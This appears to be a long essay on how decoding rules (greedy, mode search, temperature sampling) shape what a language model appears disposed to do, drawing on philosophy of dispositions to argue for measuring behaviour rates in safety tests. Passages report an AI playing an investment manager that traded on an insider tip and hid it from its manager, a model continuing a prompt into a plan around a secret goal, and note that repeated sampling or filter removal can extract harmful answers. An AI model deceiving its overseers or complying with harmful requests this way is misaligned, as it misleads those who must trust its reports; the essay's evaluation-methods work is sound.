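Yoshida and colleagues show that even a perfectly trained model's most probable output can be degenerate. The cause is what they call a low-entropy distractor, a rare kind of output with so few possible wordings that one of them can be more probable than any single good text.

Suppose a small share ε of the training examples comes from M bad texts, all equally likely, and the rest comes from N good texts, also equally likely. A perfect model gives each bad text a probability of ε/M and each good text a probability of (1 − ε)/N. The bad texts become the most probable when

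ε > M ÷ (M + N)

With 10 bad texts, the threshold depends on the number of good ones:

| Good texts | Share of noise needed to take over the mode |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 3 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ |

Yoshida and colleagues put the number of possible translations of a simple sentence at 20 and the number of possible abstracts of a scientific paper at 2¹⁰⁰. If one in a trillion training examples for abstracts were noise, each bad text would be more than 10¹⁷ times as probable as any particular good abstract. But a person sampling from the model would get a bad text only once in a trillion tries.

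The same arithmetic applies to the house-number example from Zhang and colleagues, but there the model had assigned probabilities incorrectly. Here the noise is in the data, so a model that left it out would be less accurate, and better training can't remove the problem.

Real data does contain such noise. Yoshida found that 0.39% of the 1.9 million German-English pairs in Europarl, a widely used collection of translated speeches from the European Parliament, have German text on one side and nothing on the other. At that rate, if a translator makes more than eight independent two-way choices, the probability is spread over so many good translations that none is more probable than the empty text. Alpaca's "no output" tag is also rare, appearing only 28 times in 52,000 training examples, yet it was the mode for 4.6% of the instructions.

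The results for MarianMT also fit this explanation. As the Chinese sentences got longer, the average probability of an empty translation fell slightly, from about 10 to about 9 in 100,000. But the number of good translations grew much faster than this probability fell, so each good translation became less probable and the empty translation was more often the mode. A tester who looked only at the mode would conclude that the model was becoming more likely to give no translation, even though the rate of empty translations was falling.

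Errors in the model are a cause too, alongside noise in the data. Yoshida says that the empty story endings definitely reflect such an error, because the story data is much cleaner than translation data. The error probably arose because the extra training on stories didn't completely replace what GPT-2 had learned about when a text should end. Developers also often remove empty pairs from translation data before training, so a model that still gives the empty text some probability has made a kind of error. Yoshida replies that many truncated translations remain. One Europarl pair translates a German clause about a song's lyrics as "And". After seeing many translations that stop too soon, a model could reasonably give some probability to one that stops at once.

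The same reasoning applies to any output that can be worded in only a few ways. Yoshida suggests that a chatbot's stock refusal could be its most probable output even at a probability of 1%.

### What lies beneath the empty mode

If degenerate outputs are only a thin layer on top of the good ones, removing them should uncover good text. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable text of a fixed length. One Chinese headline reports that bombs at Thai tourist sites killed four people. MarianMT's most probable translations of it were:

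| Required length | Most probable text | Probability, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | 37 |
| 4 tokens | Four people died | 9.9 |
| 8 tokens | In Thailand, four people died. | 3.1 |
| 10 tokens | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 2.4 |
| 12 tokens | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 6.8 |

The empty text is only about five times as probable as the 12-token translation. For eight of ten randomly chosen sentences with empty modes, the most probable 12-token output was grammatical. For the story model, all 30 randomly chosen fixed-length modes were grammatical and relevant. None consisted of one word repeated over and over, which Yoshida had worried would happen.

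When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original sentence, many of the most probable translations were still too short, at between 30% and 50% of the original length. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on BLEU and beam search 37.0, so the most probable translation of the right length was slightly better than the usual output.

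The fixed-length modes are at most 12 tokens long, because exact search for longer ones took too much computation. Yoshida and colleagues used an approximate method for LLaMA, whose degenerate modes weren't due only to length. They trained a classifier to predict whether an unfinished answer would turn out well, and added its prediction to the score in beam search. Human raters preferred the resulting answers 55.0% of the time and those from ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time, with the rest tied.

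So high probability and good writing are compatible, which matters more for building translation systems than for measuring dispositions. The most probable output of a given length is still a single wording, and the researcher has chosen in advance what kind of output to rule out. That choice can be difficult. For example, a chatbot that repeats the prompt may be malfunctioning, or it may be proofreading the text as asked.

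### When a sample is worse than the mode

Yoshida and colleagues also describe a case in which the mode is better than a sample. Suppose a perfect model has learned from good 100-word stories in which each word independently has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has 10 misspellings on average, and the chance of a story with none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But the mode has no misspellings, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than misspelled.

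The mode is useful to a reader who wants a clean story, but not to a tester who wants to know how well the model spells, because it would make the model seem never to make a mistake. Scattered errors make the mode look better than the model's ordinary output, while low-entropy distractors make it look worse, and a tester can't tell from the mode alone which has happened.

### Greedy text and repetition

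Greedy decoding avoids the empty output as long as some other token is more probable than the end marker at the first step. Its typical failure is instead repetition, which Holtzman and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2020 in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. In Yoshida's summary of that work, GPT-2 wrote repetitive text under beam search, while the per-token probability of human text was much lower and varied more from one token to the next. Holtzman and colleagues argued that people don't try to write the most probable sentence, so a program shouldn't either when the task is open-ended.

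According to *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), each repetition raises the probability of the next one. Once the repeated token is the most probable, greedy decoding keeps selecting it, and the model continues until it reaches the maximum length its operator has set.

A repeating text isn't necessarily the mode. It was in the toy model of Mudireddy and colleagues because every string had the same length, but a real model has to write an end marker to finish. Yoshida explains that after the word "cat" has appeared 20 times, a 21st is extremely probable, but the end marker becomes less probable with every repetition. The complete text therefore has a low probability even though nearly every token in it was highly probable. Greedy decoding can produce text that is neither the mode nor typical of what the model writes.

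As with empty modes, repetition gets worse when a task allows many answers. Yoshida describes an experiment by Riley and Chiang, who trained translation models on source sentences with some of the words missing. Greedy translations were too long and repetitive when little of the source was left, and the repetition decreased when more of it was available.

### Why reasoning models loop

Better training data and larger models made loops less common in ordinary chatbots, but loops returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

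Every reasoning model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperature. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, looped in 76% of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Harder problems usually caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones. Raising the temperature removed most of the looping. Pipis and colleagues write that most providers therefore recommend a sufficiently high temperature, citing the pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. In its model card for Qwen3 8B, NVIDIA also advises against greedy decoding when the model reasons.

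OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on answers from a teacher model, QwQ-32B. The student looped in 30% of its greedy answers, while the teacher looped in 4%. A student that had copied the teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues take this as evidence that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

To study how such errors lead to loops, they trained small models on an artificial puzzle. The model has to travel from a starting point to a junction with five branches and then along the one branch that leads to the goal. In the training examples, each move goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn, but choosing the right branch is hard. A model that can't tell the branches apart divides the 0.7 equally among them, giving each 0.14, so going back, at 0.3, becomes the most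 probable move.

Greedy decoding then tends to go back and forth between the start and the junction, although the model gives the forward branches a total probability of 0.7. The same kind of split led to the refusal of the borderline request under greedy decoding in the first section. In the experiment, greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of trials, while picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%.

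A higher temperature reduces this kind of looping without correcting the probabilities behind it. In a version of the puzzle whose training examples also explored wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 needed 67.4 moves on average, while a perfect learner would need 24.6. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. Part of the looping under greedy decoding comes from a real weakness in the model, which sampling makes less visible.

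In a second puzzle, greedy decoding failed even though the model had learned almost the right probabilities. The training examples show a search that picks one of the five branches at random, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if it was the wrong one. A perfect model would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model gave probabilities such as 0.15 or 0.25, and its errors persisted, so the same branch was the most probable on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option, so it went down the same branch repeatedly.

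The model reached the goal in 44% of trials with greedy decoding and in about 99% with sampling at the positive temperatures tested. At temperature 1, its routes were also almost exactly as long as those of the process it had learned from, at 29.6 moves against 29.9. A tester who used only greedy decoding would conclude that the model fails more often than it succeeds.

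## What does it mean for a model that answers at random to have a disposition?

Greedy decoding and sampling gave opposite results in that puzzle, even though the model's probabilities were the same. To decide which result shows how the model is disposed to behave, we need to say what a disposition is.

A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. An object can have one without ever showing it, as a fragile glass does if nobody drops it. Most philosophical accounts start from objects like an ordinary glass, which nearly always respond when triggered. A sampled language model is more like a glass that breaks in 1% of drops, so that glass is a useful test for each account.

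### What would it do?

The simplest account of a disposition, the simple conditional analysis, holds that an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Ryle, Goodman and Quine among the supporters of this analysis and sets out the standard counterexamples to it.

C. B. Martin's counterexample is a device called an electro-fink. It is attached to a dead wire, senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire, and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it isn't disposed to conduct while it is dead. The device can also work in reverse, switching off a live wire at the moment of contact.

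A mask blocks a disposition's response without removing the disposition. A glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if struck, but it is still fragile. *Teleological Dispositions* retells Alexander Bird's example of a poison that is disposed to kill when swallowed but wouldn't kill a person who takes the antidote.

Suppose a chatbot company's software passes every dangerous-looking request to a more cautious model. This works like the reversed electro-fink, because the request that would reveal the original model's tendency to give harmful answers also takes that model out of the conversation. A filter that deletes harmful answers works like the packing material. The product wouldn't give a harmful answer in either case, but a tester couldn't conclude that the model inside lacks the tendency.

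The 1% glass causes a different problem. Vetter explains in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that the standard theory counts "it would break if dropped" as true only if the glass breaks in all the closest possible situations in which someone drops it. Our glass breaks in some of them and survives in others, so neither "it would break" nor "it would survive" is true. Alan Hájek calls a disposition "minkish" if an object has it but might not display it when triggered, and *Minkish dispositions* describes such cases as entirely familiar.

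The same problem arises for a sampled model on any prompt that it might either refuse or comply with. Greedy decoding removes the problem, because each prompt then leads to one answer and "it would refuse" is either true or false. This is an advantage of identifying a model's disposition with its single most probable answer. But "it would refuse" is then a claim about a program that always takes the top token. For the borderline request in the first section, that program refuses, while the most common sampled behaviour is compliance. In that case, greedy decoding acts much like a mask, because it stops compliance from appearing without changing the model's probabilities.

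### Chances and proportions

In the 1950s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a kind of disposition, which he called a propensity. A propensity belongs to a whole experimental arrangement. If a glass has a 1% chance of breaking when dropped, the glass, the floor and the height of the drop together have a propensity of 0.01 to produce a break.

Philosophers disagree about what would display this propensity. *Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability* finds two answers in Popper's work: the long-run frequency of breaks and the outcome of a single drop. D. H. Mellor's answer was that every trial displays the chance distribution itself, so each drop of our glass displays the same 0.01 chance of breaking, whether or not the glass breaks.

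A language model calculates its next-token probabilities before the program draws a token, so anyone who has the weights (the numbers that training adjusted) can read those probabilities, whereas nobody can see a falling glass's chance of breaking. Reading them still doesn't give the chance that the model will refuse, which is a sum over an enormous number of whole texts. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reasoning model may already have committed to an answer in its written reasoning. The probabilities just before the final answer then apply only to that line of reasoning.

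Another objection to Popper's approach is that it is circular, because it can't explain probability if we need probability to say what a propensity is. The objection matters less for a language model, because the model's probabilities come from a known calculation.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman reached a similar view from a different direction in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). Their definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is:

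x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases

A C-case is a fully specific way for the circumstances to occur, such as a drop from exactly one metre onto a surface of a certain hardness. One of their examples is a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on a particular corner with just the right angle and force. The block breaks in too few cases to be fragile. The definition also allows for degrees, so one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of cases. A plain conditional doesn't allow this, because it is either true or false. Safety researchers often make comparisons of this kind, such as when they report that one model complies with harmful requests more than another.

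Whether the 1% glass fits the definition depends on why it breaks 1% of the time. It might always break in one kind of drop out of a hundred and never in the others, or it might have a 1% chance of breaking in every kind of drop. In the second case, there is no kind of drop in which the glass would definitely break, so its proportion is zero. Vetter raises this problem with an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every drop, which is plainly fragile but also has a proportion of zero.

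Manley and Wasserman suggest replacing "would" with "would probably". Vetter replies that, on one reading, this describes a disposition to have a high chance of breaking, not a disposition to break. The same complaint applies to Mellor's view. Vetter prefers to treat each case as an entire possible course of events, including how the chances turn out. On this approach, both of our glasses break in 1% of cases.

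Computers usually draw a model's tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. The prompt, the settings and the seed together therefore determine the answer, apart from small technical variations. Each seed is a separate case, and the behaviour's per-prompt rate is the proportion of seeds that lead to it.

The two glasses also correspond to two kinds of model. Suppose one model complies with every harmful prompt 1% of the time, and another always complies with one prompt in a hundred and never with the rest. Sampling gives both an average compliance rate of 1%, but a greedy test would normally give 0% for the first and 1% for the second. Someone who wants a harmful answer from the first model can repeat the request until it complies, which would take about a hundred tries on average. Repetition doesn't help with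 the second model, so they would have to find a prompt it complies with.

Vetter mainly objects that "suitable" has no clear meaning. She suggests that an ordinary fragile object breaks in at least 70% of drops. Manley and Wasserman imagine a man called Fred who is disposed to become violent in the evening and does so on about a third of evenings. If fragility is a disposition to break in any situation, including sitting in a cupboard, a fragile object may break in less than 1% of situations.

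In safety work, the rate at which a behaviour matters can depend on how bad it is and how often people will use the model. A 1% chance of a rude reply may be tolerable in a product where a 1% chance of deleting a customer's files is not. Testers can report the rate and let whoever makes the decision set the threshold.

A harder problem is how to compare proportions when there are infinitely many cases. The model's distribution gives a weight to each possible output for a single prompt, but no similar distribution weights the prompts themselves, because people can word a harmful request in endless ways. An average over prompts therefore depends partly on which prompts the tester chose.

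### Does any real possibility count?

Vetter's own account drops the trigger. A glass is fragile because it *can* break, and it is more fragile if it breaks in more of the possible cases. Vetter suggests this account may be closer to Aristotle's *dynamis*, or potentiality, than the conditional accounts are. On her account, the 1% glass has at least a weak disposition to break.

This suits anyone who worries about rare but severe harm. Taken literally, though, it is too permissive for language models, because the softmax gives every token some probability. Under plain sampling, any model can write any text, so every model would be disposed to do everything. Vetter avoids this by requiring the behaviour to occur in a sufficiently large proportion of the relevant cases. For a sampled model, that again means requiring the rate of the behaviour to exceed a low threshold.

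Dropping the trigger also loses information that a safety tester needs, such as whether a model gives dangerous instructions only when asked or also volunteers them. Vetter acknowledges a similar difficulty with a person's disposition to sneeze when near flowers.

The proportion account is the most useful of these for a model that answers at random. "Would" requires the behaviour in all the relevant cases and "can" requires it in at least one, so a rate covers both and everything in between.

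### What has the disposition?

A model's weights produce probabilities, which a decoding rule turns into text such as a refusal. A disposition to refuse could therefore belong to the weights, to the weights together with a decoding rule, or to the deployed product with its hidden instructions and filters.

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis describes a disc that would cause a sensation of yellow in him if they came together. We could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the two form a system that has the disposition. Lewis adds that the choice doesn't matter in simple cases, but it does for a language model, because the same weights behave differently with different decoding rules. Aboulalaâ describes temperature and top-p as changes to the law of the random process that produces the text.

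Take again the model whose first token determines whether it refuses (probability 0.99) or complies (0.01):

| Decoding rule | Share of answers that comply |
|---|---|
| Greedy | none |
| Temperature 0.5 | about 1 in 9,800 |
| Temperature 0.7 | about 1 in 710 |
| Temperature 1 | 1 in 100 |
| Temperature 2 | about 1 in 11 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | none |

All six rows describe one disposition under different conditions if the disposition belongs to the weights alone, but they describe several systems with different dispositions if it belongs to the weights and decoding rule together. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) seems to assume the combined view, because it describes the outputs a model "is disposed to give" as more variable at higher temperatures, and the temperature is set by an engineer rather than contained in the weights.

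Which view to take depends on who will use the result. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change the decoding rule and remove the filters, so its developer needs to know what the weights make possible under any settings. Users of a closed chatbot encounter only the product, with its settings and filters in place. Some philosophers hold that a glass in packing material isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Similarly, a filtered chatbot may have no disposition to give harmful answers even though the model inside it does.

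A single conversation could also be what has the disposition. According to Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers considers the model, the hardware running it, "virtual instances" of the model, and threads. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. Congdon thinks the question of physical location leads to a dead end. Conversations do differ in their dispositions, though. In the example above, the model complies 1% of the time, but an answer that has begun with the compliant token always continues to comply.

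### Which temperature is the reference?

The best candidate for the weights is a temperature of 1 with no truncation. As *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes, developers typically use the temperature setting when a model generates text, not when they train it, so the probabilities a base model learns from text are the ones it has at temperature 1. Alignment training changes what those probabilities mean, as the first section explained, but temperature 1 is still the only setting at which the model samples from them unaltered.

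For a product, the reference should be the settings it runs on. For example, NVIDIA recommends a temperature below 1 and top-p truncation when Qwen3 8B reasons, so a test at temperature 1 could overstate or understate how often users of that configuration will see a behaviour. Greedy decoding is the right reference only for products that decode greedily.

### A distribution over characters

All of this assumes that there is one thing whose behaviour varies. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, instead describe a model as a simulator that can play an endless number of characters. It maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, rather than settling on one at the start, and the distribution narrows as the conversation continues. They compare the chatbot to an improvising performer rather than an actor with a script.

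Their main example is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user has the chatbot generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. This couldn't happen if it had chosen an object at the start.

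*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a stricter version. The model must secretly pick a number from 1 to 10 and answer only "DONE". The tester decodes greedily until the final question, so every game reaches it in the same state, and then samples the answer. If different games end with different numbers, the difference must come from the sampling of that answer.

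*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) explains why this happens. It proves that an agent whose only memory is the visible conversation can't guarantee both that its secret stays the same and that the other player can't deduce it. If two games have the same visible conversation, the agent is in the same state in both, so nothing can make the secret "cat" in one and "piano" in the other. Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden internal monologue would solve the problem by giving the chatbot somewhere to record its choice.

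Without such a record, a chatbot's answers may contradict each other. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model might agree that its object is heavier than an elephant and later agree that it is lighter than a cat. According to *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), an assistant that claims to have picked a number when it has not makes a false statement about its own state, even if unintentionally.

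But *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that a model's internal state can settle on its eventual answer before any of that answer is visible, even when the answer is wrong. The random draw that decides an answer may therefore come well before the words that reveal it. This doesn't mean that a chatbot keeps a secret object in mind throughout a game of twenty questions.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no "true authentic voice". If that is right, neither a refusal produced by greedy decoding nor a threat produced by sampling reveals what the model is really like. How often each character appears can still be the model's disposition. Naming a cat in 30% of regenerated replies is a stable feature of a model, even if the chatbot had not chosen a cat before replying.

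Their argument is about base models, and they leave open how far it applies after further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that later training refines one character, the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with that character. Training changes the probability of different hypotheses about the Assistant. For example, training a model to give incorrect medical answers makes it more likely that the Assistant is malicious or sarcastic, which affects its answers to unrelated questions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

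If the Assistant persona dominates a trained chatbot's output, a single answer is a better guide to the chatbot's dispositions than it would be to a base model's. The chatbot could still have a small probability of acting as a malicious Assistant, and greedy decoding would be a poor way to find that out.

### Accidents and tendencies

The main objection to counting rare samples as evidence of a disposition is that they occur by chance. Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, but it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

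Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for the mistake of treating a sampled falsehood as the model's preference when its scores favoured the truth. Shkolnikov's targets include an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, sampled at a temperature of 0.9, in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. Shkolnikov argues that the sampled behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish a preference from the effects of random selection and of the text already generated. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) makes the related argument that randomness adds indeterminacy to a model's output but not authorship.

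These are good reasons not to infer an intention from a sample, but they don't show that the model lacks a disposition, because a disposition doesn't require an intention. A glass can be fragile without intending to break, and Shkolnikov's coins have a propensity of one quarter to produce the misleading combination. The random number generator determines which answer appears on a particular run, but the weights and the decoding rule determine whether the model complies in 1% of runs or 20%.

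The argument about authorship doesn't favour greedy decoding either. Shkolnikov himself writes that taking the top token adds no further choice by the model. Ranking the scores also discards information, because a model that gives the truth a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 both rank it first.

Still, some rare samples are accidents, in which plain sampling happened to pick an implausible token. Coherence is one way to identify them. If a model writes one strange word and then returns to its refusal, the word was probably a slip. But two hundred tokens of accurate, well-organised harmful instructions can't be a series of slips, because even 20 independent draws with a probability of 1% each would all occur together only once in 10⁴⁰ tries. Once the answer had begun, the model must have given high probabilities to the words that followed.

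Coherence isn't enough to show a disposition, however, because language models tend to continue a text the way it started. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the opening of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with a coherent plan to make paperclips. They consider it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this goal, and suggest that it came from familiar stories about AI. The result shows how the model continues such an opening, but not how often it would write one itself.

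Harmful answers are better evidence of a general tendency when they recur across different versions of a request. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a request, samples 100 answers to each, and gets 20 harmful answers out of 2,000. If the rate is 1% for every version, we would expect at least one harmful answer to about 13 of the 20 versions. If all 20 harmful answers came from one version, the model would have a weak spot for that version, which is a real disposition but doesn't suggest a general tendency.

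Claims about a model's beliefs or desires need even broader evidence. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for dispositionalists, having a belief or desire means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. How often a model gives a particular answer to one prompt can't establish that it has such a set.

It also matters whether the behaviour changes sensibly with circumstances. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two false reports in the trading scenario. Denying a real trade protects the gains, while admitting to a trade that never happened brings no advantage. If a model made each false report in 2% of answers, random error would be a reasonable explanation. If it falsely denied trades in 6% of answers and falsely admitted them in 0.1%, it would be making false reports mostly when they brought an advantage, even though the greedy answer might be truthful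 every time. Shkolnikov applies the comparison to the ranking of scores, but it works equally well with rates. In his experiments on two families of open-weight models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the proposed mechanism, while other tests showed that what the recipient knew could affect the model's preference for deceiving.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest testing a chatbot by both regenerating its replies and changing the circumstances. A chatbot that is making things up will give very different answers each time. One that repeats outdated information, such as naming France as world football champions after Argentina's victory in 2022, will keep giving much the same answer. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer may also give consistent answers to any one buyer. But it would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to one who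 knows only the age, so a tester can expose the pattern by playing both buyers.

A developer should respond differently to an accident than to a tendency. Top-p truncation at 0.95 removes many stray tokens, and in the table above it also removed the compliant opening, which had a probability of 1%. But if another wording of the same request raises that probability to 10%, the same truncation keeps the opening, and the model complies with one request in ten.

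## Can a model that usually complies still refuse under greedy decoding?

Yes, because greedy decoding keeps only the most probable opening, whereas truncation removes a behaviour only if its opening is improbable enough. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 30% of the time, a greedy test will count that prompt as entirely safe or entirely unsafe. How much this distorts a safety score depends on how the rate of harmful answers varies between prompts and on how the model's answers begin.

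### When the greedy answer follows the majority

In the simplest case, every answer is either harmful or harmless, and the greedy answer is always of the more common kind. A greedy test then counts a prompt as harmful if its per-prompt harm rate is above one half. A sampled test gives the mean of the rates on average. The difference between the two scores is

greedy bias = (share of prompts with a harm rate above ½) − (mean harm rate)

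The bias can be negative, positive or zero, as these invented sets of 100 prompts show:

| Harm rates of the prompts | Greedy score | Sampled score | Greedy bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at 5% | 0% | 5% | −5 points |
| 20 at 70%, 80 at zero | 20% | 14% | +6 points |
| 10 at 60%, 80 at 5%, 10 at zero | 10% | 10% | 0 |

In the first set, the greedy test misses all the harm because the chance of a harmful answer stays below one half on every prompt. In the second, it counts 20 prompts as always producing harmful answers, although the model answers each of them harmlessly 30% of the time. The scores for the third set match only because these two kinds of error cancel out, so greedy answers can be unrepresentative even when the scores are equal.

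According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper on the drawbacks of deterministic decoding, the main effect of greedy decoding on safety tests is to hide every harmful behaviour except the most probable one. Greedy decoding also hides every refusal that isn't the most probable answer. For a model with effective safety training, hiding harmful behaviour is usually the larger effect, because many prompts draw harmful answers at a low rate and few draw them more than half the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that pattern by sampling the same prompts thousands of times.

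The bias is small if most rates are close to 0% or 100%. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open-weight models, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Most prompts got fairly stable labels. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label, and 6.7% to 12.0% had the same label on fewer than 16 of their 20 answers.

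Almost nine in ten requests involving copyright were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were, so the size of the greedy bias depends on which subjects a test includes. One request for harmful instructions led to 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant ones, so any single label would misdescribe more than half of the model's answers to it.

Turning a rate into a yes or no also makes the result fragile near the threshold. If two tokens have almost the same probability, a rounding error can change which one greedy decoding picks. In Larsen's repeated greedy runs, between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label, although some of those changes came from the judge, not the model.

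### When a refusal has the most probable opening

The greedy answer doesn't have to follow the majority, as the borderline request in the first section showed. A simpler invented example lets us work out when the two differ. A model responds to a harmful request with one of four openings:

| First token | Probability | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.40 | refuses |
| Here | 0.25 | complies |
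| Sure | 0.20 | complies |
| To | 0.15 | complies |

The model complies with this prompt in 60% of samples, but its greedy answer begins with "I" and refuses. On a test of 100 such prompts, the greedy harm score would be 0% and the sampled score about 60%. If greedy answers always matched the majority of samples, the two scores could differ by at most 50 points.

We can work out how common compliance has to be before the greedy answer complies. Let c be the compliance rate, a the share of refusals that begin with the most common refusal opening, and b the share of compliant answers that begin with the most common compliant opening. The two leading openings then have probabilities of (1 − c) × a and c × b, so the greedy answer refuses when

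c < a ÷ (a + b)

If refusals and compliant answers are equally uniform, a equals b and the threshold is one half, as before. In the example, a is 1 and b is 0.25 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.42, so the threshold is about 71%. To calculate the greedy bias for a whole test, we replace the ½ in the earlier formula with each prompt's threshold.

This calculation assumes that the first token determines whether the model complies or refuses. Sometimes a later token does, because "I" can begin a refusal or "I'd be happy to help". Answers that open as if complying and then decline seem to be rare. Howard and colleagues found only 31 such answers among 8,512 greedy refusals by seven models.

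*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in multiple-choice tests. "Computer" and "PC" can mean the same thing, but they split the probability between them, so a wrong answer with only one usual wording can be more probable than either. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this can't change the model's choice if the total probability of wordings outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

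A similar condition applies when the first token settles the behaviour. If the top token has a probability above one half, all the others together have less, so no other behaviour can be more common. In the example, "I" has a probability of only 0.40, so the condition fails. A tester who can read the model's probabilities can check this for each prompt without drawing any samples.

Real models begin refusals more uniformly than other answers. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and studying chatbots, reports that for Llama 3 8B, "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26.

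*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) studied questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The large majority of refusals began with "I", but almost no compliant answers did. Llama-3.1-8B's compliant answers began with "The" 31.2% of the time and "To" 28.2%. If every refusal began with "I" and those shares held for a single question, greedy decoding would pick "I", and so refuse, until the compliance rate passed 76%.

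That threshold is probably too high for most questions. The shares are pooled over many questions, and the compliant answers to any one question may nearly all begin the same way, which would bring its threshold closer to one half. The average of 0.95 for "I" also means that the model usually refuses most plainly harmful requests, as it does under greedy decoding. The kind of error in the example can occur only on borderline prompts.

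### Refusals as low-entropy outputs

Safe answers are also more uniform than harmful ones after the first token. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 attempts to get harmful answers from each of four small models and measured the average entropy per token of the replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.477 in safe answers and 1.161 in harmful ones. Safe answers also had lower entropy in the other three models, by 0.365 to 0.502. They attribute this to safety training on a limited set of refusal templates.

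Assuming that these entropies use natural logarithms, Llama-3.1-8B was in effect choosing among about 1.6 tokens per step in a safe answer and 3.2 in a harmful one. This difference compounds with each token. After 20 tokens at those averages, a typical refusal would be roughly 870,000 times as probable as a typical harmful text, if each probability is conditional on the model having begun that kind of answer. This supports Yoshida's suggestion that a stock refusal could be a low-entropy distractor, and therefore the most probable output, even at a probability of 1%.

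Greedy decoding is less extreme than a search for the mode, because it chooses an opening before it reaches most of those 20 tokens. Even so, a refusal is the greedy answer only if its opening is the most probable one, which is unlikely when the refusal rate is 1%.

Shen and colleagues interpret the entropy gap as a sign that models "know" when to refuse. But low entropy in a refusal shows only that the model has few ways to continue it, not how often the model refuses. In the example with four openings, the model would still comply 60% of the time even if the refusals had almost no entropy after "I".

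Their training experiment does confirm that low-entropy answers tend to be refusals. They rewarded models for low entropy alone, using 15,000 prompts with no safety labels. After training, Llama-3.1-8B resisted an average of 99.1% of attempts across 20 attack methods, up from 84.3%.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Much of this uniformity may come from how developers train models to refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that a version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

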